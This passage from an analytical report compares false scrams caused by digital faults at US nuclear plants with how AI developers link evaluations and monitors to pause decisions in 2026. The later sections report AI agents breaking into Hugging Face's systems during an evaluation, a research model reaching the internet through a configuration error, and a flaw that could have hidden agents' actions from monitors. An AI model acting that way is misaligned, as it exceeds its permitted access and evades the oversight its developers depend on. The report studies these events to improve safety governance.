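although the true share is 5 per cent. The recorded figures are therefore compatible with the assumption in the voting example. They are hard to reconcile with a share as low as 0.055 per cent, the level below which independent faults would have produced most of the false scrams in that example.

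The international database has other gaps. By the end of 2011 it held 99 events, and participants had completed and published 82 of them. France, Japan and Canada, which the agency listed among countries with many digitally controlled plants, were not taking part. Some participating countries lacked the staff to enter their events promptly. Of the published events, 34 were transient and 15 intermittent, so in most cases the fault could disappear before anyone examined the equipment, as at Dresden.

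Unusually, Bickel's review gives the operating time as well as the number of events. The systems had run for more than 1.27 million hours, or about 145 years, so there was roughly one event per year of operation and one common-cause event every five or six years. These figures count failures of digital protection systems rather than shutdowns, and many of the failures may never have affected the reactor. Later designs may also fail at different rates from this first generation of equipment.

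### Whether digital upgrades reduce trips

At an August 2009 meeting transcribed in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems Subcommittee* (2009), EPRI's Robert Austin hypothesised that digital controls are more reliable than the analogue ones in many US plants and that their failures are no more severe. He added that very few owners, perhaps none, had gone back to analogue controls. That is weak evidence of better reliability, because analogue equipment is becoming obsolete and hard to maintain, so an owner might keep a disappointing digital system for lack of an alternative.

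Austin's colleague Ray Torok gave an example from about 1990. Before installing its first digital feedwater controls, one plant listed every problem it had ever had with the analogue system. It tried to design the new system to prevent each one, and succeeded in nearly every case. By the plant's accounting, the new system paid for itself during the first startup by avoiding trips.

Sieber replied that the plant could have done the same with an analogue system. A second controller that takes over when the first fails can indeed be built with either technology. But digital controllers can more easily check themselves and compare readings from several sensors, so owners tend to get redundancy as part of a digital upgrade. Quinn and colleagues estimated that redundant electronic controls for each feedwater valve could have prevented most, and possibly all, of the feedwater control trips with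 electronic causes.

Removing all 22 of those trips would have been a modest gain. The United States had 104 reactors at the time, or 572 reactor-years over the five and a half years, so an average reactor would have avoided one trip every 26 years. Better controllers would also have done little about the feedwater valves themselves. In 8 of the 10 trips that began with a valve, the failed part was in its compressed-air supply. Sieber suggested at the meeting that plants would need fewer digital feedwater controls if they had better valves.

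Digital upgrades can also cause trips. Quinn and colleagues proposed controls that automatically reduce the reactor's power when a feedwater pump stops, so that the remaining pumps can keep up. This reduction, called a runback, could prevent a scram. But one plant in the international database tripped because its turbine runback logic was wrong and it lost control of the turbine. Torok acknowledged that some utilities were surprised by digital systems they had installed, and then realised that their original failure analysis was poor.

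Settling the question would require comparing the trip rates of plants with digital controls to those of plants with analogue controls. At the meeting, the subcommittee's chairman, George Apostolakis, asked how widely US reactors used digital systems, and Torok said he did not think EPRI had specific data. Two years earlier, Sieber had known of 38 installed systems, mostly feedwater controls, turbine controls and rod position indicators. EPRI had collected more than eight times as many events as there were systems on that list, so it was probably also counting many smaller devices. Sieber had also read three years of event reports and found that digital systems had "earned their share" of them.

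A type of system's share of the reports is a poor guide to how often it fails unless we also know how many such systems are in use. Suppose digital and analogue feedwater controls each caused 13 of the 26 trips in the Idaho study. If the plants had fewer digital controls than analogue ones, the digital controls would have caused more trips per system.

| Reactors with digital feedwater controls | Digital trips per 100 reactor-years | Analogue trips per 100 reactor-years |
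|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.4 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 11.4 |

The same 26 trips could mean that digital controls are four times worse than analogue ones or four times better.

Comparing each plant before and after its upgrade would avoid a national count, but it would be biased in favour of the upgrade. Torok said owners had mostly replaced systems with a history of trouble. Some of that trouble would have been bad luck, so the number of trips would probably have fallen even with the old equipment. A fair comparison would have to include similar plants that kept their analogue controls through the same years.

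The national trip rate gives some indirect evidence, because it seems to have fallen by about a third while plants were installing more digital equipment. The 383 trips in the Idaho study come to 0.67 per reactor-year. If the 19 digital trips from 2016 to 2023 were 5.6 per cent of the total, there were about 340 trips in that period, or 0.45 per reactor-year. The two studies may not have counted trips in quite the same way. Digital faults caused only 0.025 trips per reactor-year in the later period, about a ninth of the fall in the overall rate.

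So the new faults have probably added few trips, and the overall trip rate has still fallen a lot. It is less clear how much digital upgrades contributed to that fall. Redundant feedwater controls may have helped, because they address the largest source of avoidable trips in the Idaho study, but better maintenance, better valves and the closure of some older reactors could also have lowered the rate.

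## Design rules that keep a data fault from stopping a plant

To keep a data fault from shutting down a reactor, engineers have to stop the bad traffic or value before it reaches the pump, valve or trip logic. Most methods are old and fairly simple, but some also make it harder for a true signal to get through.

### Dividing the network and limiting traffic

The routers that join network segments do not normally pass on broadcast frames, so each frame reaches only the devices on its own segment. If a plant has 300 devices on one undivided network and each sends 10 broadcast frames a second, every device receives about 3,000 a second. A controller that takes 100 microseconds to read each frame, as in the earlier Browns Ferry example, uses 30 per cent of its processor time reading them. Splitting the network into ten equal segments reduces this to 3 per cent.

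A storm also stays within its own segment, so it matters which devices share one. Putting the two recirculation pump drives on separate segments, for example, keeps one storm from stopping both pumps, and some boiling-water reactors can keep running on one.

A traffic limit, like the one in the firewalls that TVA installed after the 2006 shutdown, protects a controller even from a storm on its own segment. But a simple limit discards commands along with unwanted traffic. Suppose the firewall admits 500 frames a second during a storm of 10,000, and the operators' control station repeats its command to the pump 20 times a second. If the firewall discards frames at random, about 5 per cent of them get through, including roughly one command a second. A better firewall first rejects frames from devices that have no reason to address the pump, then limits the rest. The drive also needs a safe response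 to missing commands, usually to keep the pump at its current speed and raise an alarm.

Weiss (2007), in *Network Design and Testing*, suggested that the Browns Ferry storm might have come from an overloaded switch, a faulty device or a network scan, in which a program contacts every device to find out what is connected. Four of the about 12 people he telephoned told him of similar events at non-nuclear sites. Weiss called for guidance on designing plant networks, testing them once installed and monitoring their performance. A load test at installation might have revealed the weakness of the pump drives before the storm.

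### One-way links to the office

Office staff need data from the plant, but the plant rarely needs anything from the office. A one-way link, or data diode, uses a fibre-optic cable with a transmitter at the plant end and only a receiver at the office end, so office computers cannot send anything back through it, whatever their software does.

A firewall that allows only plant computers to open connections is weaker than a one-way link, because data can flow both ways once a connection is open. If the control system at Hatch 2 had opened the connection, such a firewall could have let the office computer's reset through. A one-way link would have blocked the reset and preserved the automatic supply of chemical data, which engineers gave up when they removed the connections in 2008. It would probably have made no difference at Browns Ferry 3, because the control network there had no outside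 connection.

The receiver on a one-way link cannot acknowledge a message or request a repeat, so the sender may transmit everything twice. If one message in 1,000 is lost at random, both copies are lost only about once in a million, but sending twice does not help when the receiver is switched off. Staff must also bring updates into the plant by another route, often a laptop or memory stick, and either can carry malicious software.

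Completely isolating a pump drive from the network prevents engineers from checking its temperature or error log remotely, so they may miss early signs of a fault that later stops the pump.

### Separating communication from control

In the Browns Ferry drives, network traffic probably competed with pump control for the same processor. Designers can avoid this with a second processor that handles the network and writes the latest values into a small shared memory. The control processor reads this memory at a fixed point in each cycle and accepts no interrupts from the network.

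If the control processor repeats its program every 50 milliseconds and takes 0.2 milliseconds to read the shared memory, it spends only 0.4 per cent of its time on outside data, even when a data storm locks up the communication processor completely. The values in the memory then go out of date, so each needs a counter that goes up with every update. When the counter stops, the control program can ignore the old value and rely on its own measurements.

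NRC staff recommended this arrangement for safety systems in DI&C-ISG-04, their interim guidance on digital communications. The 2009 revision lists faults that a safety system should withstand, including late messages, repeated messages and broadcast storms. An earlier draft, the NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2007), limits the guidance to digital systems proposed for safety-related service, so the guidance would not have applied to the recirculation pump drives.

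### Checking values and marking missing data

Software can reject a reading that is outside the instrument's range, changes faster than the plant could, or disagrees with other instruments.

| Fault | Range check | Rate-of-change check | Comparison with other channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken wire gives zero current | Detects it | Detects the sudden drop | Detects it |
| Reading freezes | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it once the plant changes |
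| Reading drifts slowly | Misses it until the drift is extreme | Misses it | Detects it if the others are steady |
| Pressure disturbance in a shared line | Misses it if the reading stays in range | Detects it | Shows a conflict, but perhaps not which channels are wrong |
| Blank value stored as zero | Misses it if zero is a possible reading | Detects it if the normal value is large | Detects it if the others still have data |

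At Hatch 2 in 1990, two of the four level channels falsely showed low water. Comparing the channels would not have revealed which pair was faulty, because two disagreed with the other two. A rate-of-change check could have identified the faulty pair if their readings fell faster than water can leave the vessel.

Designers must again choose whether the software trips the channel or holds its last value when it rejects a reading. A rate check also requires a good estimate of how fast the real quantity can change. If the designers set the permitted rate too low, the software will reject true readings in the fastest accidents, when those readings matter most.

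Storing a blank value as zero causes trouble because zero is often a valid measurement. The usual remedy is a quality flag, a label sent with each value that marks it as good, doubtful or missing. In the earlier invented example of the Hatch synchronization, a restarted office program overwrote a flow of 500 with a new zero. If the program had marked its value as missing until it received a real measurement, the control system could have rejected the zero.

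Every program that handles a reading has to preserve the flag that marks it as invalid and act on that flag. Suppose software averages three flow readings: 500, 500 and a missing value stored as zero. The result is 333, which looks like a one-third drop in flow. If the software leaves out the missing value, the average is 500.

Missing data can also suppress a trip. Many programming languages represent a missing measurement by a value called "not a number", and any less-than or greater-than comparison with it counts as false. An instruction to trip the reactor if the flow is below 50 will therefore never trip it on missing data, while an instruction to trip it unless the flow is at least 50 always will. The two instructions give the same result for every numerical reading, so tests that use only ordinary readings won't reveal the difference.

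### Testing updates away from the plant

To test the Hatch 2 update usefully, engineers would have needed an office computer, a copy of the control system and the plant's synchronization software running between them. They could have filled the copy with known values, installed the update, rebooted each machine in turn and checked whether any value had changed.

Even a good copy of the plant differs from it in some ways, so when staff install an update also matters. If the software mistake that scrammed Browns Ferry 3 in February 2007 had happened during a refuelling outage, the reactor would already have been shut down.

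However, American plants usually refuel only every 18 to 24 months, which is a long time to leave a known security flaw uncorrected, as the worm at Davis-Besse showed. A one-way link eases this conflict because staff can update office computers quickly without putting the controls at risk, and save changes to the controls for an outage.

### What a filter costs

Designers can prevent many false trips by filtering a signal, which smooths out brief spikes but delays the response to a real change. If the input changes suddenly, the output of a simple filter covers about 63 per cent of the change in one time constant, τ.

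Suppose a disturbance makes a level reading drop by 60 inches for 0.2 seconds, and the scram setpoint is 24 inches below the normal level. The filtered reading drops by

60 × (1 − e^(−0.2/τ)) inches.

The table compares this with a real emergency in which the level falls steadily by 5 inches a second. All the figures are illustrative.

| Time constant | Largest filtered drop from the false signal | Result of the false signal | Delay of a real scram | Extra fall in level before the scram |
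|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60 inches | False trip | None | None |
| 0.1 seconds | 52 inches | False trip | 0.1 seconds | 0.5 inches |
| 0.5 seconds | 20 inches | No trip | 0.5 seconds | 2.5 inches |
| 2 seconds | 6 inches | No trip | 1.9 seconds | 10 inches |
| 10 seconds | 1 inch | No trip | 6.9 seconds | 34 inches |

A half-second filter prevents the false trip and delays a real one only slightly. Longer filters prevent no additional false trips in this example, and the 10-second one lets the water level fall almost three feet during the delay. The safety analysis has to include the delay, so a designer who adds a filter may also have to move the setpoint closer to normal operation, which brings back some of the false trips.

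A filter can also hide a real danger completely if the danger is a rapid oscillation. For a swing that repeats every T seconds, the filter multiplies its height by

1 / √(1 + (2πτ/T)²).

A filter with a time constant of 6 seconds reduces a power swing that repeats every 2 seconds to about 0.053 of its actual size, so a swing of 28 per cent of full power would appear as one of 1.5 per cent. Designers therefore keep a separate trip on unfiltered neutron power, and many boiling-water reactors also have monitors that detect oscillations. These monitors can also cause a false trip, as the blown fuse at Dresden 3 showed.

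### The rules for protection systems

Federal rule 10 CFR 50.55a(h) makes certain industry standards for protection systems legally binding. When Congress asked in 2007 about links between safety and non-safety equipment, the NRC cited the main requirement, that credible failures in other systems must not prevent the safety systems from performing their functions. It also said its reviewers aimed to ensure that no modem or other connection gave outside networks access to safety systems.

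This requirement guards against missed trips, so a plant still meets it when a non-safety controller stops the feedwater and the protection system then scrams the reactor.

The standard a plant must meet depends on when it received its construction permit. According to the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), plants with permits from before 1971, such as Browns Ferry, may follow their original licensing basis or the 1991 edition of a standard called IEEE 603. Plants with permits from 1971 to May 1999, such as Hatch 2, may use either that edition or an older standard, IEEE 279. Newer applicants must use the 1991 edition of IEEE 603.

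The NRC proposed in December 2025 to add the 2018 edition. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on 1 September, gives 30 October 2026 as the expected date of the final rule. The older editions therefore still applied at the start of October.

The 2018 edition has a new clause on common-cause failure, but the NRC proposed to make only its first sentence binding. That sentence would require designers to address common-cause failures that could "degrade or defeat the safety system function". The shared sensing line at Hatch 2 in 1990 did not degrade or defeat the scram function, since the reactor shut down. The wording therefore doesn't fit false trips well, even though common-cause failures often produce them.

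Branch Technical Position 7-19, now in its ninth revision, gives NRC reviewers broader guidance. It mainly covers hidden design defects that disable every copy of a digital safety system at once. The plant's owner can provide a different kind of backup, or show that the defect is sufficiently unlikely or that the plant could withstand the failure. The Commission has recently allowed owners to rely more on risk estimates in making that case.

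The guidance also covers spurious operation, in which the defect makes equipment act when it should not. An unnecessary scram is usually the mildest result. If the same defect opened several relief valves or started and stopped pumps in the wrong combination, it could put the plant in a condition outside the original safety analysis.

### The cyber-security rule

A second rule, 10 CFR 73.54, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, covers more of the plant but addresses attacks. Owners must protect computers and networks that serve safety, security and emergency functions, along with supporting equipment whose compromise would harm those functions. They must have several layers of defence and evaluate changes to the protected equipment before making them. Existing plants had until 23 November 2009 to submit their plans.

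In 2010 the Commission decided that the rule also covers equipment outside the nuclear part of the plant if it could affect the reactor and cause an unplanned shutdown. Such equipment plausibly includes feedwater controls and recirculation pump drives. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned in 2014 to narrow the rule's scope, and the NRC (2021) refused.

Owners can follow either of two standard approaches, the Nuclear Energy Institute's NEI 08-09, *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2010), or the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71. Plants generally separate their control networks from the office network with a one-way device or leave them unconnected. This separation also prevents some accidents, because a one-way link blocks faulty synchronization messages as well as malicious ones.

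The reporting record shows that the cyber-security rule has little to do with accidental faults. In *Modernizing Security Requirements*, a proposed rule published in June 2026, the NRC wrote that no plant had ever used the special notification procedure for cyber-security events, which dates from 2015. Owners reported the 19 digital trips counted by Liu and colleagues under the ordinary event rules, and the NRC now proposes to have cyber-security events reported under those rules too.

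The same proposal would cut about 19 per cent of the controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71, to focus on safety and security rather than general good practice. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance lists 12 January 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

### A full digital protection system at Limerick

The Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, which has two boiling-water reactors, will be a large test of these rules. In January 2026 the NRC (2026) allowed its owner, Constellation, to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital protection system, and said that no other operating American plant had been approved to do this. Constellation (2026) put the cost at $167 million. According to World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*, the equipment will be installed in phases, and the digital control rooms will be fitted during refuelling outages.

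Using a single platform leaves the plant with fewer kinds of equipment to maintain, but it allows one software defect to affect functions that used to be separate. Schumacher (2024), in *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project*, described a second, diverse protection system to guard against this. It would run on the plant's distributed control system, which uses different equipment from the main protection system.

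This arrangement makes a missed trip less likely, but it adds equipment that could act by mistake. It also puts a backup on a non-safety control system. If that system also ran the feedwater, one fault could cut off the water and disable the backup. 50.55a(h) would still require the main protection system to work independently.

Even within the main system, extra processors do not always count as protection. Safety equipment is split into divisions, each with its own power supply. An early version of DI&C-ISG-04, the NRC's *Highly Integrated Control Rooms*, allowed owners to claim credit only for redundancy between divisions. A second processor in the same division would not count, because both can fail together if they lose their shared power.

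### Whether the rules would have prevented the shutdowns

The protection systems at Browns Ferry 3 and Hatch 2 worked, so compliance with 50.55a(h) would not have prevented either main case. Better communication processors or diverse backups inside those systems would not have helped, because the pumps and the feedwater had already stopped.

The cyber-security rule might well have prevented the Hatch shutdown if it had been in force in 2008. Technicians already knew about the two-way link, and an approved plan would have given them a legal reason to remove it or make it one-way. The duty to evaluate changes in advance is less certain to have helped, because it applies to equipment the owner has listed as needing protection, and an office computer for chemical data might not have been listed.

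The rule would have been less useful at Browns Ferry, where the control network was already isolated. A thorough plan might have included traffic limits to defend against a deliberate flood of data, and those limits would also have stopped an accidental one.

For non-safety equipment, the NRC relies more on results than on design requirements. Its maintenance rule requires owners to monitor equipment whose failure could cause a scram, and the agency inspects a plant more closely after too many unplanned scrams, as it did at Browns Ferry 1. These pressures and the lost revenue give owners an incentive to prevent scrams, but they work best on faults that recur. An owner whose pump drives have never been exposed to a broadcast storm has no past failures to prompt a fix, and will find the weakness beforehand only by testing for it.

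## How AI developers' rules connect automated tests to a decision to pause

A pause trigger is a condition that an AI developer states in advance and that should halt a model's training or deployment once the model meets it. The simplest version would work like a reactor's protection system, with an evaluation pipeline in place of the sensors. The pipeline is the chain of tasks, test software, graders and statistics that turns a model's behaviour into a score. Training would stop when the score crossed a set limit.

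METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the safety policies of large AI developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that most of the developers describe dangerous levels of capability and check evaluation results against them. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a score above the limit starts a review by people, who then decide whether anything has to stop.

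### What a high or low score leads to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research, with two levels for each area, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

No single test can establish that a model has reached the level, so OpenAI relies on "scalable evaluations", automated tests that measure something related and easier to score. Each has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached it. OpenAI automated these tests because it was releasing models more often. According to The Decoder, after reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews, its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, credited automation with helping the company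 strike "a good balance".

The automated tests must run before a release. OpenAI tests a model during training only if it expects the model to pose a severe risk before release, so a high score can come too late to pause training.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has a similar structure. Its "early warning evaluations" estimate how close a model is to a critical capability level, and an alert threshold is meant to flag that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. The threshold can draw on expert opinion as well as scores, so even the alert need not be automatic. Google DeepMind makes a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment only if they are capable enough to undermine the earlier conclusion.

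Under OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules, a low score can end a review more easily than a high score can stop work. If OpenAI's automated tests stay below their thresholds, its reviewers may conclude that the model is not dangerous and recommend nothing further. Google DeepMind may use automated benchmarks to confirm that an updated model is still below a critical level. Reviewers will usually recheck a falsely high score, but they may not recheck a falsely low one. Reactor designers have the opposite priority and accept some false trips to keep missed trips rare.

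OpenAI partly makes up for this by treating any one test as a lower bound on what a model can do. It tests versions that rarely refuse dangerous requests and gives them the best supporting software available.

### Who confirms the result

At OpenAI, the scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can accept that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that the model has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may mean attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by an outside organisation. The rules call for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the test method was.

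The group only makes recommendations, and the company's leadership appoints the group's members. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind's staff assess it, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan. If they find that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is sensible when the threshold was too low, much as a plant recalibrates an instrument that acts too early, but it also lets a company move a limit that its own model has just crossed. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review, calls the governance section thin and objects that the framework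 relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

### What has to stop

After a High rating, OpenAI must hold back the release until it has adequate safeguards, but it can continue training under tighter security. A Critical rating requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself sets. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, criticizes the sections on safeguards for not specifying how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

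Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model outside the company. For models that can automate AI research, it also requires them before risky internal uses. The framework states that neither requirement applies to further development. Training does depend on protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft, but the company can judge that its existing security is good enough. A high test score therefore does not directly halt training.

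Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed. That conclusion rests on a written argument about safeguards rather than on a test score compared with a set limit.

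The other two companies' rules also take rivals into account, whereas a reactor's setpoint does not depend on how other utilities run their plants. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind can count a competitor's weaker safeguards as a reason its own release adds little risk.

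### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, so there is a short record to compare with the rules.

| Pause | What led to it | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Failures during internal use | Access to a model built for long tasks |
| OpenAI, July and August | The break-in at Hugging Face, with added urgency from early results on Astra | Runs with code or internet tools, then two weeks of some training |
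| OpenAI, 7 August | Test results and expert assessments of Astra | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| Anthropic, August | Apparently, break-ins by its own models | Riskier training environments and outside cyber evaluations |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training of its most capable models |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's existing pre-release tests did not catch the failures behind the first of these pauses, so a rule based on those tests would not have triggered it. Staff noticed the problem while using the model and withdrew access.

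The Hugging Face case was more serious. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the incident and to preliminary evidence about Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

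Of these pauses, the Astra decision of 7 August came closest to a test score triggering a rule, but people still weighed the test results that prompted it and chose what to stop. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that evaluations over the previous few days, together with expert assessments, had led it to conclude the night before that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. It paused any internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls.

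Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required this slowdown. The framework's wording would have supported a stronger step, halting development, if OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical, but OpenAI had said only that it couldn't exclude that rating. By the time it confirmed the rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had also judged the safeguards good enough for release. The full halt therefore never applied to Astra as a whole, although parts of its training did stop.

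The 25 days between the two announcements suggest how long confirmation can take. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system, and it succeeded. If OpenAI had waited for these results before acting, the work would have continued under the old controls for more than three weeks.

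In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company paused training of its most capable models, had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and repaired the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), but did not disclose this until 23 October. The company said training restarted 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

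In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic had checked its own models after OpenAI's disclosure and found evidence that they too had breached real systems during evaluations. The order of events suggests that Anthropic was responding to those breaches rather than to a capability score.

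People made the decision in all of OpenAI's cases, usually after something had already gone wrong. Axios quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying the company had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety, which also leaves the decision to people.

OpenAI has promised to revise its framework. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to do so before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August 2026 it still described the revision as future work. Its August and September posts on Astra use the 2025 definition of Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* pointed out that it is not yet known whether the new version will make the emergency measures permanent.

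### Monitors that stop work by default

In August, OpenAI introduced a stricter rule based on monitoring what a model is doing, rather than on capability tests, which estimate what it could do. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. As Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune, staff must pause the training run or evaluation unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

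This is fairly similar to the manual scram at Browns Ferry 3, which a written procedure required. A person still has to act, but doubt is a reason to stop. The rules for capability scores, by contrast, allow work on a model to continue while reviewers consider whether it has crossed a threshold.

For customers, OpenAI went further and let the monitors stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT, the user may be asked to review the action and continue. For software that calls the model directly, the task ends. OpenAI acknowledges this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A false alarm affects only one customer's task, which may be why the company accepts automatic stops. Staff decide whether to stop a training run, and the company's leadership decides what happens to a whole model.

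Monitors can also miss agents' actions. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times.

### The case for automatic triggers

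Speed is the simplest argument for letting a signal stop the work automatically. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported earlier warning signs. An automatic stop could have acted sooner, but only if someone had connected it to the right run. OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every run that used tools at the time, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

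The argument from speed is much stronger for monitors than for capability tests, because an agent that is breaking into a computer can do more damage every minute. A model that has just scored highly on a test does not become more capable unless training continues, so a few days of checking may be acceptable if staff restrict what the model can do in the meantime.

Commercial pressure is a better reason to make capability thresholds automatic. The executives who decide whether to pause also answer for revenue and release dates, and Axios noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock-market listings. The two critiques of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks object to how much discretion the companies keep. An automatic trigger would reduce that discretion, but so would giving the decision to an outside body.

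A company that can rewrite its own rules can avoid an automatic pause. It chooses the tests and thresholds, and it can change either before a test produces an unfavorable result. Anthropic removed its pledge by publishing a new version of its policy. An automatic trigger would withstand pressure only if changing it were slow, public or subject to someone else's approval.

### The case for human confirmation

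The main counterargument is that scores can be wrong. OpenAI asks its reviewers to consider the quality of the test as well as the result. Google DeepMind writes that the science is still developing and that assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare.

Suppose a developer tests 50 versions of its models in a year, and one has really crossed a dangerous level. The test flags a real crossing 95 per cent of the time, and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the other 49 versions. The expected number of alarms is

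0.95 + 49 × 0.04 = 2.91 per year.

Only about a third of these alarms, or 0.95 on average, would be correct. OpenAI wants its tests to have both high precision (most alarms are right) and high recall (they catch most real crossings). This test has excellent recall but poor precision.

Suppose that a full pause lasts 30 days and that experts need 5 days to check an alarm. They dismiss 90 per cent of false alarms, but also 10 per cent of true ones. These figures are invented.

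| Rule | Days lost to false alarms per year | Days work continues after a true alarm | Chance that a real crossing leads to no full pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score alone causes a full pause | 59 | 0 | 5% |
| Experts check first, then pause | 6 | 5 | 14.5% |
| Work stops at once, and experts may restart it | 15 | 0 | 14.5% |

Checking before stopping loses much less time than relying on the score alone. Stopping at once and then checking loses only about nine more days a year, and it removes the five days in which a dangerous model keeps running. OpenAI did part of this with Astra when it restricted the work before confirming the rating.

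Both rules that involve experts depend on the experts being willing to confirm true alarms. If pressure to release the model led them to dismiss 30 per cent of true alarms instead of 10 per cent, the chance of missing a real crossing would rise from 14.5 to 33.5 per cent. Stopping the work immediately would not solve this problem, because the same people could restart it five days later. A developer could reduce the risk by requiring reviewers outside the company to agree before work resumes.

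## AI evaluation results that changed because of the measuring system

Several published AI test results changed in 2026 although the models stayed the same. The causes included a mistake in a statistical fit, wrong answer keys and a change in the software that runs a test. If a pause trigger acts when a score exceeds a limit, faults that inflate scores make false trips more likely, and faults that lower scores make missed trips more likely. The pauses of 2026 had other causes, so these cases show only how such faults could affect a trigger.

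### A mistake in the fitted curve

METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. As METR (2026) explained in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, each model attempts about 230 tasks several times, and software fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

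Here t is the task's length, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Until 3 March 2026 the fitting software also penalised large values of β. Statisticians often use such penalties to keep a curve from following noise, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of METR's tasks, so its results determine the upper part of the curve much better than the 50 per cent point. A shallower curve fitted to the same successes falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length. When METR corrected the mistake, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 per cent.

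The mistake therefore favoured a false trip for any rule based on the 50 per cent horizon. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, and there the error went the other way. From the curve,

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

With slopes invented for illustration, a model with a time horizon of 12 hours and a slope (β) of 0.6 has an 80 per cent horizon of 71 minutes. If the penalty shifts the fit to 14.5 hours and a slope of 0.5, the 80 per cent horizon drops to 54 minutes. The same mistake would set off a 13-hour trigger based on the time horizon, but stop a 60-minute trigger based on the 80 per cent horizon from going off.

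### A threshold between two published values

METR first estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, according to the news site Aigazine. A correction lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. No developer had a rule to pause once a model passed 13 hours. Based on the dates in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, such a rule would have required a pause on 20 February, and the correction would have removed the reason for it 11 days later, on 3 March.

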